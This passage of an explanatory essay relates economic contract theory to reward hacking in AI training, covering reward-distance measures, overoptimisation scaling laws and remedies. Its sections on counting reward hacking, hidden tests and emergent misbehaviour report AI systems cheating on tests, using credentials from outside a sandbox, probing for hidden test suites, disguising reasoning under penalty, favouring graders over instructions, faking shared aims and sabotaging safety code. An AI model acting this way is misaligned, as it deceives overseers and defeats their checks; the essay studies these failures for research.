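Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Suppose the set of policies contains some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds in any finite MDP, even if the set includes only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. If the set is finite and its policies do not all behave alike, however, every reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the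 same value.

The theorem rests on the same geometry as Baker's angle. As in the linear program for MDPs, a policy's total reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, just as the garage's gain is linear in the mechanic's activities. Two linear functions increase under exactly the same small changes only if their coefficient vectors point in the same direction. In the garage, one more unit of repair work with 1.5 fewer units of honest diagnosis raises the count of repairs by 1.75 and lowers the gain by 0.5, so the count is hackable. For an MDP, Skalse and colleagues also had to show that small changes in a policy can shift the state-action frequencies in every direction that the transitions allow.

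But Baker's formula covers only the particular way the mechanic responds to a higher bonus, and that response increases the garage's gain. For this theorem, Skalse and colleagues count a pair of rewards as hackable if any harmful change exists, whether or not training would find it. They describe their definition as arguably too strict.

### Contracts and rewards with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to contracts to explain why proxies leave things out. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars regard writing one as routinely impossible, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort and courts can't verify some facts. Reward designers can't foresee everything either, their time also costs money, and current methods can't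 teach a program to recognise some of what they care about. Both contract drafters and reward designers may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to a self-driving car. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly but has difficulty rewarding it for making room for other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed less strongly than the designer could. Their paper offers a framework for research and does not prove a theorem about such a car.

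"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" points out that law and custom fill gaps in employment contracts but not in reward functions. A worker paid a fixed amount per box carried will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could lead to legal trouble, disapproval and shame. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no such reason to avoid the vase.

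### The multitask model applied to AI

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems. An output has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides a fixed budget, such as computation, among the qualities, with diminishing returns to each. The designer gives quality i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ, which is zero if the evaluation doesn't cover that quality. The system acts as if its own weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

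Wang and Huang prove that the system allocates less than the ideal amount of its budget to every quality outside the evaluation, as long as the actual and ideal amounts are both positive. This is because those qualities keep only a share 1 − λ of their proper weight, while the others keep a larger share and the total budget stays the same. Wang and Huang themselves call this an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result.

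Their main addition is a distortion index, the system's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. An employer rarely knows how a measure responds to each kind of effort, which Baker calls g, but a developer can compute it by differentiating the reward model. The developer still has to learn f from experts or users and estimate λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

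They claim that a system spends too much effort on any evaluated quality whose index is above 1. This is wrong as stated, because with a fixed budget, the effort spent on each quality depends on how its index compares with the others. For example, if three qualities each have a true weight of 1, returns equal the square root of effort, λ = ½ and the budget is 3, the ideal is to spend 1 on each. If the evaluation gives them weights of 3, 1.2 and 0, their indices are 2, 1.1 and 0.5, and the system spends 2.20, 0.66 and 0.14. The second quality receives a third less than it should, even though its index is above 1.

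Wang and Huang also consider systems that use many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that checks five qualities per tool would then cover at most 91% of the qualities for ten tools and 10% for 100. They conclude that hacking grows without bound as developers add tools. The fall in coverage follows from their assumptions, but the growing harm does not, because the additional qualities might matter very little. Their first theorem shows that some loss exists but does not relate its size to coverage.

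They report no experiment, but they propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation ignores. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, a system would start to spend resources on making its output harder to evaluate. This is close to the manipulation that Holmstrom and Milgrom discussed, with the system's budget as the new variable.

### A worker without a wage

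These pay models address moral hazard, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes as arising when an action is costly to the agent and others observe it imperfectly. One can object that the theory does not apply to an AI system, because it has no dislike of work, receives no wage and cannot resign.

The option to resign matters little. In the economic models, it determines the fixed part of the pay, which divides the surplus between employer and employee but does not affect how the employee works.

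The agent's dislike of effort matters more. It makes tasks compete, though limited computation or limited resources can do that too, as in the papers by Wang and Huang and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. It also determines how strong the incentive should be. A mechanic who had a fixed amount of effort and didn't dislike work would divide that effort the same way at any positive bonus, with two parts going to repairs and one part to misleading customers. Similarly, multiplying every reward in an MDP by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so Baker's formula for the best bonus has no counterpart there.

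RLHF's penalty for departing from the reference policy plays a role similar to the cost of effort in Baker's model. For small departures, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance, as Baker's cost does with effort, so 1/β acts as the bonus rate. However, the penalty does not represent anyone's labour, so a developer who cares only about the quality of the answers would not subtract it from their value. In Baker's linear model, that developer would want the strongest possible incentive. The reason for a moderate incentive has to come from elsewhere, such as the diminishing returns in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

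In reward design, the agent's actions may not be hidden. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls reward design closely related to the problem of an employer who observes the agent's actions imperfectly, but a developer can often record everything a program does. The recording helps only if someone can judge the actions, so the difficulty becomes evaluating them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves raise another objection, that employees come to a job with their own aims, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal. They reply that the system pursues the reward it was given, and that a conflict of interest arises when this reward differs from what the designer meant. This reply establishes the conflict, but the reward can still supply all of the system's aims, which a wage does not do for an employee.

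The fixed wage is the hardest of the economists' recommendations to transfer to machine learning. Its equivalent is a constant reward, which is unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition because it never ranks one policy above another. A teacher on a fixed wage still wants the pupils to learn, but an untrained program can't learn anything from a constant reward. The recommendation makes sense only for a program that already behaves acceptably, as a language model might before RLHF. In that case, it means training less or leaving out a reward that would crowd out something better.

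Standard agency theory also takes the agent's preferences as fixed, whereas training changes them. Some economists have relaxed this assumption by letting the employer choose whom to hire. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) studies a manager who divides resources between two aims, one well measured and one poorly measured. It shows that a firm can do best by hiring a manager who cares more about the poorly measured aim than the firm does. The firm can then tie pay strongly to the well-measured aim, because the manager's bias limits neglect of the other. In machine learning, the equivalent would be to instil a concern for unmeasured qualities in a program before rewarding it for measured ones. But training on the reward might erode that concern, whereas the manager's bias stays the same when pay changes.

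### The kind of match

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work within the economists' principal–agent framework. That fairly describes the question they ask, but their theorem and the multitask model's results do not follow from each other. The multitask model's builder neglects detail because a bonus redirects limited attention, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot lowers well-being because the world's resources are limited. Both models show the same kind of neglect, but it follows from different assumptions in each.

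Skalse and colleagues' theorem and Baker's formula use some of the same geometry to establish different results. Wang and Huang come closest to a theorem shared with economics, because their first result reproduces Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion about neglected tasks. But their model has no wage for the designer to set, so the theorems on when a bonus should be small, zero or negative don't apply to it.

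## Gaming by people and by AI systems, and the remedies

Manufacturing firms sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. In 1998 the economist Paul Oyer linked this pattern to sales quotas and similar pay schemes. A salesperson who needs one more order to reach this year's quota can work harder as the year ends or persuade a customer to order before the new year instead of after. Only the second is gaming, and it is hard to tell from a firm's total sales which one happened.

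### Salespeople and their deadlines

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, separated them by studying individual deals at a large software vendor, where the commission rate rose with a salesperson's cumulative sales. If the rate were 2% on the first $1 million in a quarter and 10% above that, a salesperson who closed four $350,000 deals, one per quarter, would earn $28,000. Closing all four in the same quarter would earn $60,000, or $46,000 if the salesperson gave a 10% discount to make the customers sign at the right time.

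Larkin studied close to 8,000 deals made by 412 salespeople over seven years (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). For each deal, he calculated what the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to close it when it would earn them the most. The mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. Kwak points out that the plan may still have been worth having if it made salespeople work harder, so the figure is the cost of the gaming, not the net effect of the plan.

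For *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (2013), Kishore, Rao and colleagues persuaded a pharmaceutical firm in an emerging economy to change how it paid its salespeople. The firm had paid a lump sum to those who reached a quarterly quota. It switched to a commission on every sale above a lower quota, which it set so that reaching the old quota earned the same as before. In three years of data from 458 sales territories, sales productivity rose by about 24% after the change, with the largest gains among the weaker salespeople. This estimate compares sales before and after the change in a market growing by more than 10% a year, so it depends on how well the researchers allowed for that growth.

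Under the bonus, salespeople close to the quota pulled orders forward, and those unlikely to reach it pushed orders into the next quarter. They did less of both after a commission replaced the bonus, but the commission made them neglect unpaid tasks more, such as visits to doctors that build demand for a drug but rarely produce an immediate sale. Under the bonus, salespeople who had already met their quota gained nothing from another order, and they spent more time on these tasks.

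*Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) mentions cases outside sales, including doctors who cherry-pick their patients. A surgeon who turns away the sickest patients can improve a survival record without treating anyone better. Volkswagen offered managers and engineers large rewards for meeting targets under a plan to increase American sales. Cheating was easier than improving the cars, and employees disguised the diesel engines' emissions. Cases like these show that gaming happens, but not how often it happens or whether the harm outweighs the benefits of the incentive.

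### A laboratory test

Nuno-Ledesma (2020), in *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, tested the model of distorted measures on 88 students. In each of 32 rounds, each student chose how much effort to put into two activities, while a computer played the employer. Pay depended on a measure that weighted the activities differently from the employer's gain. The angle between the two sets of weights was 17° for half the students and 71° for the others, the latter almost the same as in Baker's garage. Baker's formula gives best pay rates of about 5.4 and 1.9, respectively. Students worked half the rounds at the best rate for their own group and half at the other group's rate.

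The students' efforts were close to the predictions and moved in the predicted direction whenever the rate changed. With the badly distorted measure, the higher rate increased effort on both activities and even quality, but it lowered the employer's profit because the extra effort cost more than it was worth. With the mildly distorted measure, the lower rate reduced profit by less than the theory predicts, because the students worked harder than their pay justified.

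That asymmetry is a reason to err towards paying too little. By Baker's formula, paying 1.9 where 5.4 is best loses about 43% of the attainable surplus, but paying 5.4 where 1.9 is best makes the surplus negative. The experiment is a weaker test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since effort on one activity did not make the other harder. The students also had an on-screen calculator that worked out their pay, which few real employees have.

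### Counting reward hacking

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Given a programming task, a model reward hacked 80% of the time. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Rogero's table does not include the number of runs. If there were 20 per prompt, a ten-point gap would be two runs, so the safest reading is that the instructions made little difference.

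Later tests differ in what they count and in the situations they use. According to the online notes *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic has tested its Claude models on tasks that have no honest solution. It has also tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's actions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports those results, and Rogero collects figures from other testers.

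| System | Cases | What the testers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode | Attempted reward hacks | About 80% | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successful solutions among 731 runs on the programming test SWE-bench Pro | Retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one | 63% | Rogero |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Hacks | 37.5%, or 20% with a prompt against hacking | *Reward Hacking* |
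| Claude Mythos 5 | More than 1,800 sandbox scenarios | Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 39% | Help Net Security |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same scenarios | The same | 3.1% | Help Net Security |
| Coding agents in real use | Transcripts of coding sessions | Severe cases of overstating success or evading oversight | Nearly 2% | Rogero |

The table cannot be used to rank the models, because tasks that can only be passed by cheating produce far more cheating than ordinary work, and most of the sandbox scenarios were of this kind. Within that test, the fall from 39% to 3.1% between two models released in the same year is still large. However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly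 warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

More capable models do not consistently hack more. Rogero cites three comparisons. Two found that more capable models generally hack more, though each found an exception in a different developer's models. The third found the opposite.

Even when an AI system rarely cheats, an incentive can change its behavior in other ways. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* reports a test in which the company Goodhart Labs asked Claude Fable 5.2 to solve hard arithmetic problems without a calculator. In some runs, the tool for entering answers could also calculate. The model hardly ever used it to cheat, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of the 17 runs with this shortcut, compared with 6 of the 19 runs without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

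Larkin's 6–8% measures money lost, whereas these rates count incidents in AI tests, so they are not comparable. The closest equivalent to a loss in the AI tests is that cheating makes the results less reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimates of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of them reliable.

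### Weaker incentives

An employer whose performance measure is distorted should tie less pay to it. The counterparts in machine learning are to penalize departures from a reference model more heavily and to stop training early.

The recommender system described earlier shows how both work. Engagement e started at −3, and the user's utility peaked at e = 0 and fell back to its starting level at e = 3. If the system maximises e minus a penalty of (e + 3)²/6, it settles at e = 0. With half that penalty, it settles at e = 3, where the user is no better off than at the start. Stopping the training when e reaches 0 gives the same result as the right penalty. For both remedies, the developer must know how far engagement can safely rise, and can't learn this from the engagement score because it rises steadily throughout. The developer therefore needs a separate check on the user's well-being, even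 if it is too slow or expensive to use as the reward.

The advice to weaken incentives therefore also applies to AI systems, even though effort is not a burden to them. Some evidence suggests that longer training makes the problem worse. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what its users, developer and grader each preferred. According to Rogero, the model favoured the grader when the grader conflicted with human instructions, and did so increasingly as training progressed. This supports stopping early, but a developer would also need to know how much useful skill the later training added. The experiment did not compare penalties of different strengths.

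### More signals

Holmstrom's 1979 informativeness principle is that a contract should use any signal that carries information about what the agent did, even if the employer does not value the signal for its own sake. Suppose a salesman's sales include market-wide luck with a variance of 3 and personal luck with a variance of 1. A colleague's sales include the same market luck and independent personal luck with the same variance. Subtracting three-quarters of the colleague's sales from the salesman's reduces the noise variance from 4 to 1.75. In Baker's formula, with a single undistorted task and a risk aversion of 1, this raises the best bonus from 0.2 to 0.36.

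Reward hacking comes mostly from distortion, though, and removing noise doesn't reduce distortion. A new signal helps if it measures something the old one left out. If the garage could also measure honest diagnosis, it could pay 1 for each counted repair and 1.5 for each unit of diagnosis. The mechanic's pay would then reward both activities exactly as the garage values them, and the surplus would rise from 0.1 to 1. But if mechanics can invent diagnoses on paper, the garage will pay for those too. Even in economics the principle has limits. Georgiadis cites a 2001 result by Datar, Kulp and Lambert that an employer restricted to linear contracts may do best to ignore an informative signal.

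Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in one benchmark 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the hack. AI developers have tried using this particularly informative signal. Rogero reports that penalising such reasoning during training can teach models to disguise it while they continue to hack. Holmstrom's principle seems to recommend the penalty, but it assumes that each action affects the signal in a fixed way. A model can change what it writes without changing what it does, which makes concealment another task in a multitask problem. The reasoning may therefore be more useful if developers read it to find faults in the tests and keep it out of the reward.

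### Human and model judges

Employers often rely on a supervisor's opinion for work that no formula captures. The economic difficulty is that no court can enforce a bonus based on an opinion, so the employee has to trust the employer to pay. MacLeod and Malcomson showed in 1989 that this can work if the relationship is worth enough to both sides. Suppose an employer who withholds a bonus b loses a relationship worth S in every later period, with a discount factor of δ. Paying is worthwhile if

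b ≤ δS/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9 and S = 1, the employer can credibly promise a bonus of up to 9.

None of this applies to training a model, which cannot quit after a broken promise. But the reason for using a supervisor still applies, since a judge may notice things that a count does not capture. In the programming tests in the table, a solution that the model had looked up passed just as well as one it had worked out, and the testers found the difference by having another model read the full record of each run.

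Using a judge to award the reward is riskier than using one to audit the results, because training pushes a model toward whatever the judge overrates. In 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model it had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models. The case shows how a small bias in a judge can spread, though it was an accident and not a controlled comparison of judges with fixed formulas.

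### Hidden and random criteria

An employer can also keep the criteria vague, a strategy that Ederer, Holden and Meyer analysed in 2018. The homeowner whose bonus for speed led the builder to neglect detail could instead announce that a coin toss after the work is done will decide whether speed or detail earns the bonus. A builder who dislikes risk would then spend four of the eight hours on each, since this guarantees the same pay either way, and the job would be worth 4 again.

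The argument works only if the builder dislikes risk. If the builder cares only about average pay and each hour on speed counts for 10% more, spending all eight hours on speed earns an average of 4.4, against 4.2 for an even split. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so choosing the test at random has the same effect as rewarding the average of all the tests, and it will not make a program hedge.

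Hidden tests have a different advantage with AI systems, which can't write code that works only for the tests if they can't see them. This advantage lasts only while the tests stay hidden, and recent models have looked for them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Anthropic documented 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answers to a web-research test called BrowseComp, and two succeeded. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero concludes that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but that closing every route is usually infeasible.

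### Linear pay and partial credit

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) gave a reason to pay salespeople the same rate for every sale. Under a quota, a salesperson who sees the running total can stop selling once the quota is met or give up once it is out of reach. A constant rate removes these incentives because the next sale always earns the same commission. The pharmaceutical firm's experience supports this argument. Rigoglioso (2011) describes another case, in which a Fortune 500 company removed its quotas and sales rose by $1 million a month.

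Many programming rewards work like a quota, giving a model 1 if its code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model can either honestly solve nine parts of a ten-part task or tamper with the tests, with a 50% chance that the developer notices and gives it 0. Under the pass-or-fail reward, honest work earns nothing and tampering earns 0.5 on average. With credit for each part, honest work earns 0.9 and becomes the better choice. A reward that rises steadily helps both the model and the salesperson, although the salesperson's problem was timing and the model's is that almost succeeding earns nothing.

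Partial credit probably also shares the drawback that Kishore and colleagues found in commissions. Rewarding a program for each additional test it passes creates a constant incentive to neglect whatever the tests omit, such as readable code.

The AI evidence bears on this remedy only indirectly. Rogero describes a benchmark in which models that did not hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions, as one would expect if honest work no longer earned reward. But the benchmark varied task difficulty, not the shape of the reward. A direct test would give the same model the same hard tasks under both kinds of reward and compare how often it cheated.

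## Reward results with no known precedent

Some machine-learning work on rewards seems to have no earlier counterpart in control theory or economics. Testing whether a result is new involves stating it exactly, finding the closest earlier work and asking what that work leaves unexplained. A search that finds no precedent is evidence that the result is new, but not proof. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) shows how easily a search can fail. Its author co-wrote "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and overlapped with it a good deal. Only three other papers cited "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" in 20 years.

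### How far apart are two rewards?

Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but a learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A program trained on that reward still goes to A, so its behavior looks correct until A is out of reach and it chooses C over B. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) therefore compared rewards directly in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their distance, EPIC, ignores differences in shaping and scale because neither changes which policies are best.

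To remove shaping, let m(s) be the average reward for a random action from state s to a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

In the earlier example, with potentials of 0 for A and 10 for B and γ = 0.9, the shaping bonus was 9 for the step from A to B and −10 for the step back. Staying in A earns 0 and staying in B earns −1, so m(A) is 4.5, m(B) is −5.5 and m̄ is −0.5. The bonus for the step from A to B becomes 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0. The bonuses for the other three steps also become 0, so two rewards that differ only by shaping end up identical.

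EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, each with its mean subtracted. If that angle is θ, the EPIC distance is sin(θ/2). Baker used the angle between a performance measure and the employer's gain in much the same way, and in 1994 Feltham and Xie had described how well the two agree, which they called congruity. The 72° angle in Baker's garage example would correspond to an EPIC distance of 0.58. But Baker's employee acts only once, so there are no later states and no shaping to remove. If someone applied the angle directly to MDP rewards, two rewards with the same best policies could look very different.

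Gleave and colleagues also proved that the EPIC distance limits the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. When the best policy for one reward is judged by another, its loss is at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards. This holds even if the transition probabilities change, provided the sample covers the transitions that the best policies make. The constant is large because it includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 160 at γ = 0.9. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the practical objection that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those it was learned from, where its values may be inaccurate.

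Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, showed that EPIC treats some rewards as different even though they rank every policy in the same order. Suppose the workshop's reward for hard running is 20 if the machine survives the night and 0 if it breaks, instead of a flat 10. Half the machines break, so the average is still 10 and no policy changes in value. EPIC treats the two rewards as different because they would differ on a machine that never broke. STARC distances use the actual transition probabilities, so they treat the two rewards as the same.

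A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. It also bounds how much true reward can be lost by switching to a policy that scores at least as well on the proxy. The largest such loss, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Skalse and colleagues proved that any distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one.

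Baker's formula gives the exact loss in a milder case. At an angle of 10°, an employer who sets the best bonus loses sin² 10°, or 3%, of the possible surplus. If the policies of an MDP filled a ball, which is a simplification, the loss from the worst change the proxy allows would be sin 10°, or 17%, of the range. This loss is larger because it covers every change the proxy allows, not only the employee's response to the bonus.

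Skalse and colleagues compared 223 reward distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimating the distance was harder in a simulated robot arm with continuous states. The estimated distance between a reward and its shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance is 0, because sampling errors always add to the total. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the order was still correct.

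### Pushing a reward model too far

As a program optimises a reward model harder, its answers typically get better and then worse, even while their scores keep rising. Measuring this with human judges is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels.

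They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the measure of optimisation they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The gain in gold reward followed two formulas:

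Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast it erodes. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data, without deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so one can estimate how far it is safe to optimize against a larger one. Penalizing divergence did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

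The oldest precedent is the winner's curse. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell explained why oil companies earned so little from drilling rights they won at auction. The highest bidder tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil. Smith and Winkler showed that a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest also tends to overestimate the value of the one chosen.

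Their theorem, which Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, assumes that each estimate is right on average. Let c be the option with the highest estimate e, and let b be the option with the highest true value v. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because b is truly the best, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so on average the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate. If three options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, and with ten options it is 1.54. It shrinks when the options differ, to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 they first printed.

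Optimising a reward model selects for its errors in the same way. But the theorem concerns the gap between the estimate and the true value, and this gap can grow while the true value improves. Suppose that answer quality and the proxy's error are both normal with a variance of 1. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 then has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, so the gap and the quality have both roughly doubled.

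Gao and colleagues argued that with independent normal errors, quality must keep rising with the score, so something else caused the fall they observed. They mainly attributed the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They did not test this explanation directly.

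Rare, very large errors could also make quality fall. Suppose the proxy is otherwise perfect but gives one answer in a thousand a huge bonus that varies so much that it hides the answer's quality. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average quality of about 2.3, but this drops to about 1.2 with 1,000 answers and close to zero with 10,000. The theorem covers this case too, since it makes no assumption about the shape of the errors as long as they average zero, but it doesn't predict whether quality will rise or fall.

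The surplus in Baker's model follows a curve of the same shape as the best-of-n formula, but it falls only because of the cost of effort. Machine learning has a closer precedent. Gao and colleagues point out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had found very similar curves in toy environments.

Management scientists have since described something closer to the errors that Gao and colleagues blame. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that earlier work had demonstrated the curse only for random errors in correctly specified models. They proved that systematic errors can cause it too, even in a model that predicts past data accurately. They also designed a simulation of matching refugees to cities in which no plan could beat random assignment, yet the usual evaluation method still showed employment gains of around 60%.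 This work came after the over-optimisation curves, and it studies false gains, not a fall in the true benefit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The researchers had no gold reward, so they used the model's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

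Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provided a theory for the rising part of the curve and for how it depends on the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons. If the policy may diverge from the starting policy by at most K, the gain cannot exceed

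σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on divergence matters because picking the best of n normal draws gains roughly σ√(2 log n) and uses a divergence of about log n. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about the rest.

Aouad and colleagues' theory depends on the expected maximum of several normal draws, the same quantity as Smith and Winkler's 0.85 and 1.54. Smith and Winkler's options are equally good, so the whole maximum is error, whereas in Aouad and colleagues' theory it is the gain available to a developer who can identify the best answer.

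Their proof that one can nearly reach the limit uses a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. Any policy's average score then equals its average true reward, so optimising the proxy doesn't lead it to overestimate the true reward. Smith and Winkler had recommended the same remedy, a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If real reward models computed this expectation exactly, the fall that Gao and colleagues measured would not occur.

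Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for exact labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), it would be only 40% larger with 300,000 comparisons than with 600. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

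### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterised the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a known task, and also worked out what other kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. Every kind of data leaves something undetermined, but this may not matter for a particular use. The data are sufficient for that use if every reward change that cannot be detected from them is harmless for it.

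The workshop illustrates this with three changes: doubling every reward, adding a potential difference, and replacing the reward of 10 for hard running with 20 if the machine survives and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Doubling | Potential difference | 20 or 0 instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the best action in each state | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Data: softmax choice frequencies | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
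| Data: noisy comparisons of short clips | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Use: finding the best policy for the same machine | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Use: finding the best policy for a different machine | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |

The foreman's choice frequencies are therefore enough to find the best policy for the old machine but may not be enough for a new one. Suppose hard running breaks the new machine 46% of the time. Gentle running is still slightly better under the true reward, but hard running now looks better under the altered reward, where it earns 10.8 on average.

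A potential difference alone would be harmless, but the log-policy reward averages it over the old machine's transition probabilities, so it failed on new machines.

STARC distances ignore all three changes. According to Skalse and colleagues, Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two rewards rank all policies of a known MDP the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of these changes.

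The underlying principle is much older. In 1953, the economist Jacob Marschak argued that answering a policy question requires estimating only the combinations of a model's parameters on which the answer depends, not the whole model. Charles Manski and others later developed partial identification, in which researchers report every parameter value that fits the data instead of adding assumptions until only one remains. Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied the principle to dynamic choices in their condition for predictions that need no anchor.

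A single map that covers several kinds of data and several uses seems to be new. Econometricians mostly ask what they can learn from a given set of observed choices. But AI developers can often choose whether to collect demonstrations or comparisons, so it helps them to know which would answer their question.

### When learning to hack changes other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that training a model to exploit its tests can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in training documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments that allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage the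 code 12% of the time when asked to work on a safety research project.

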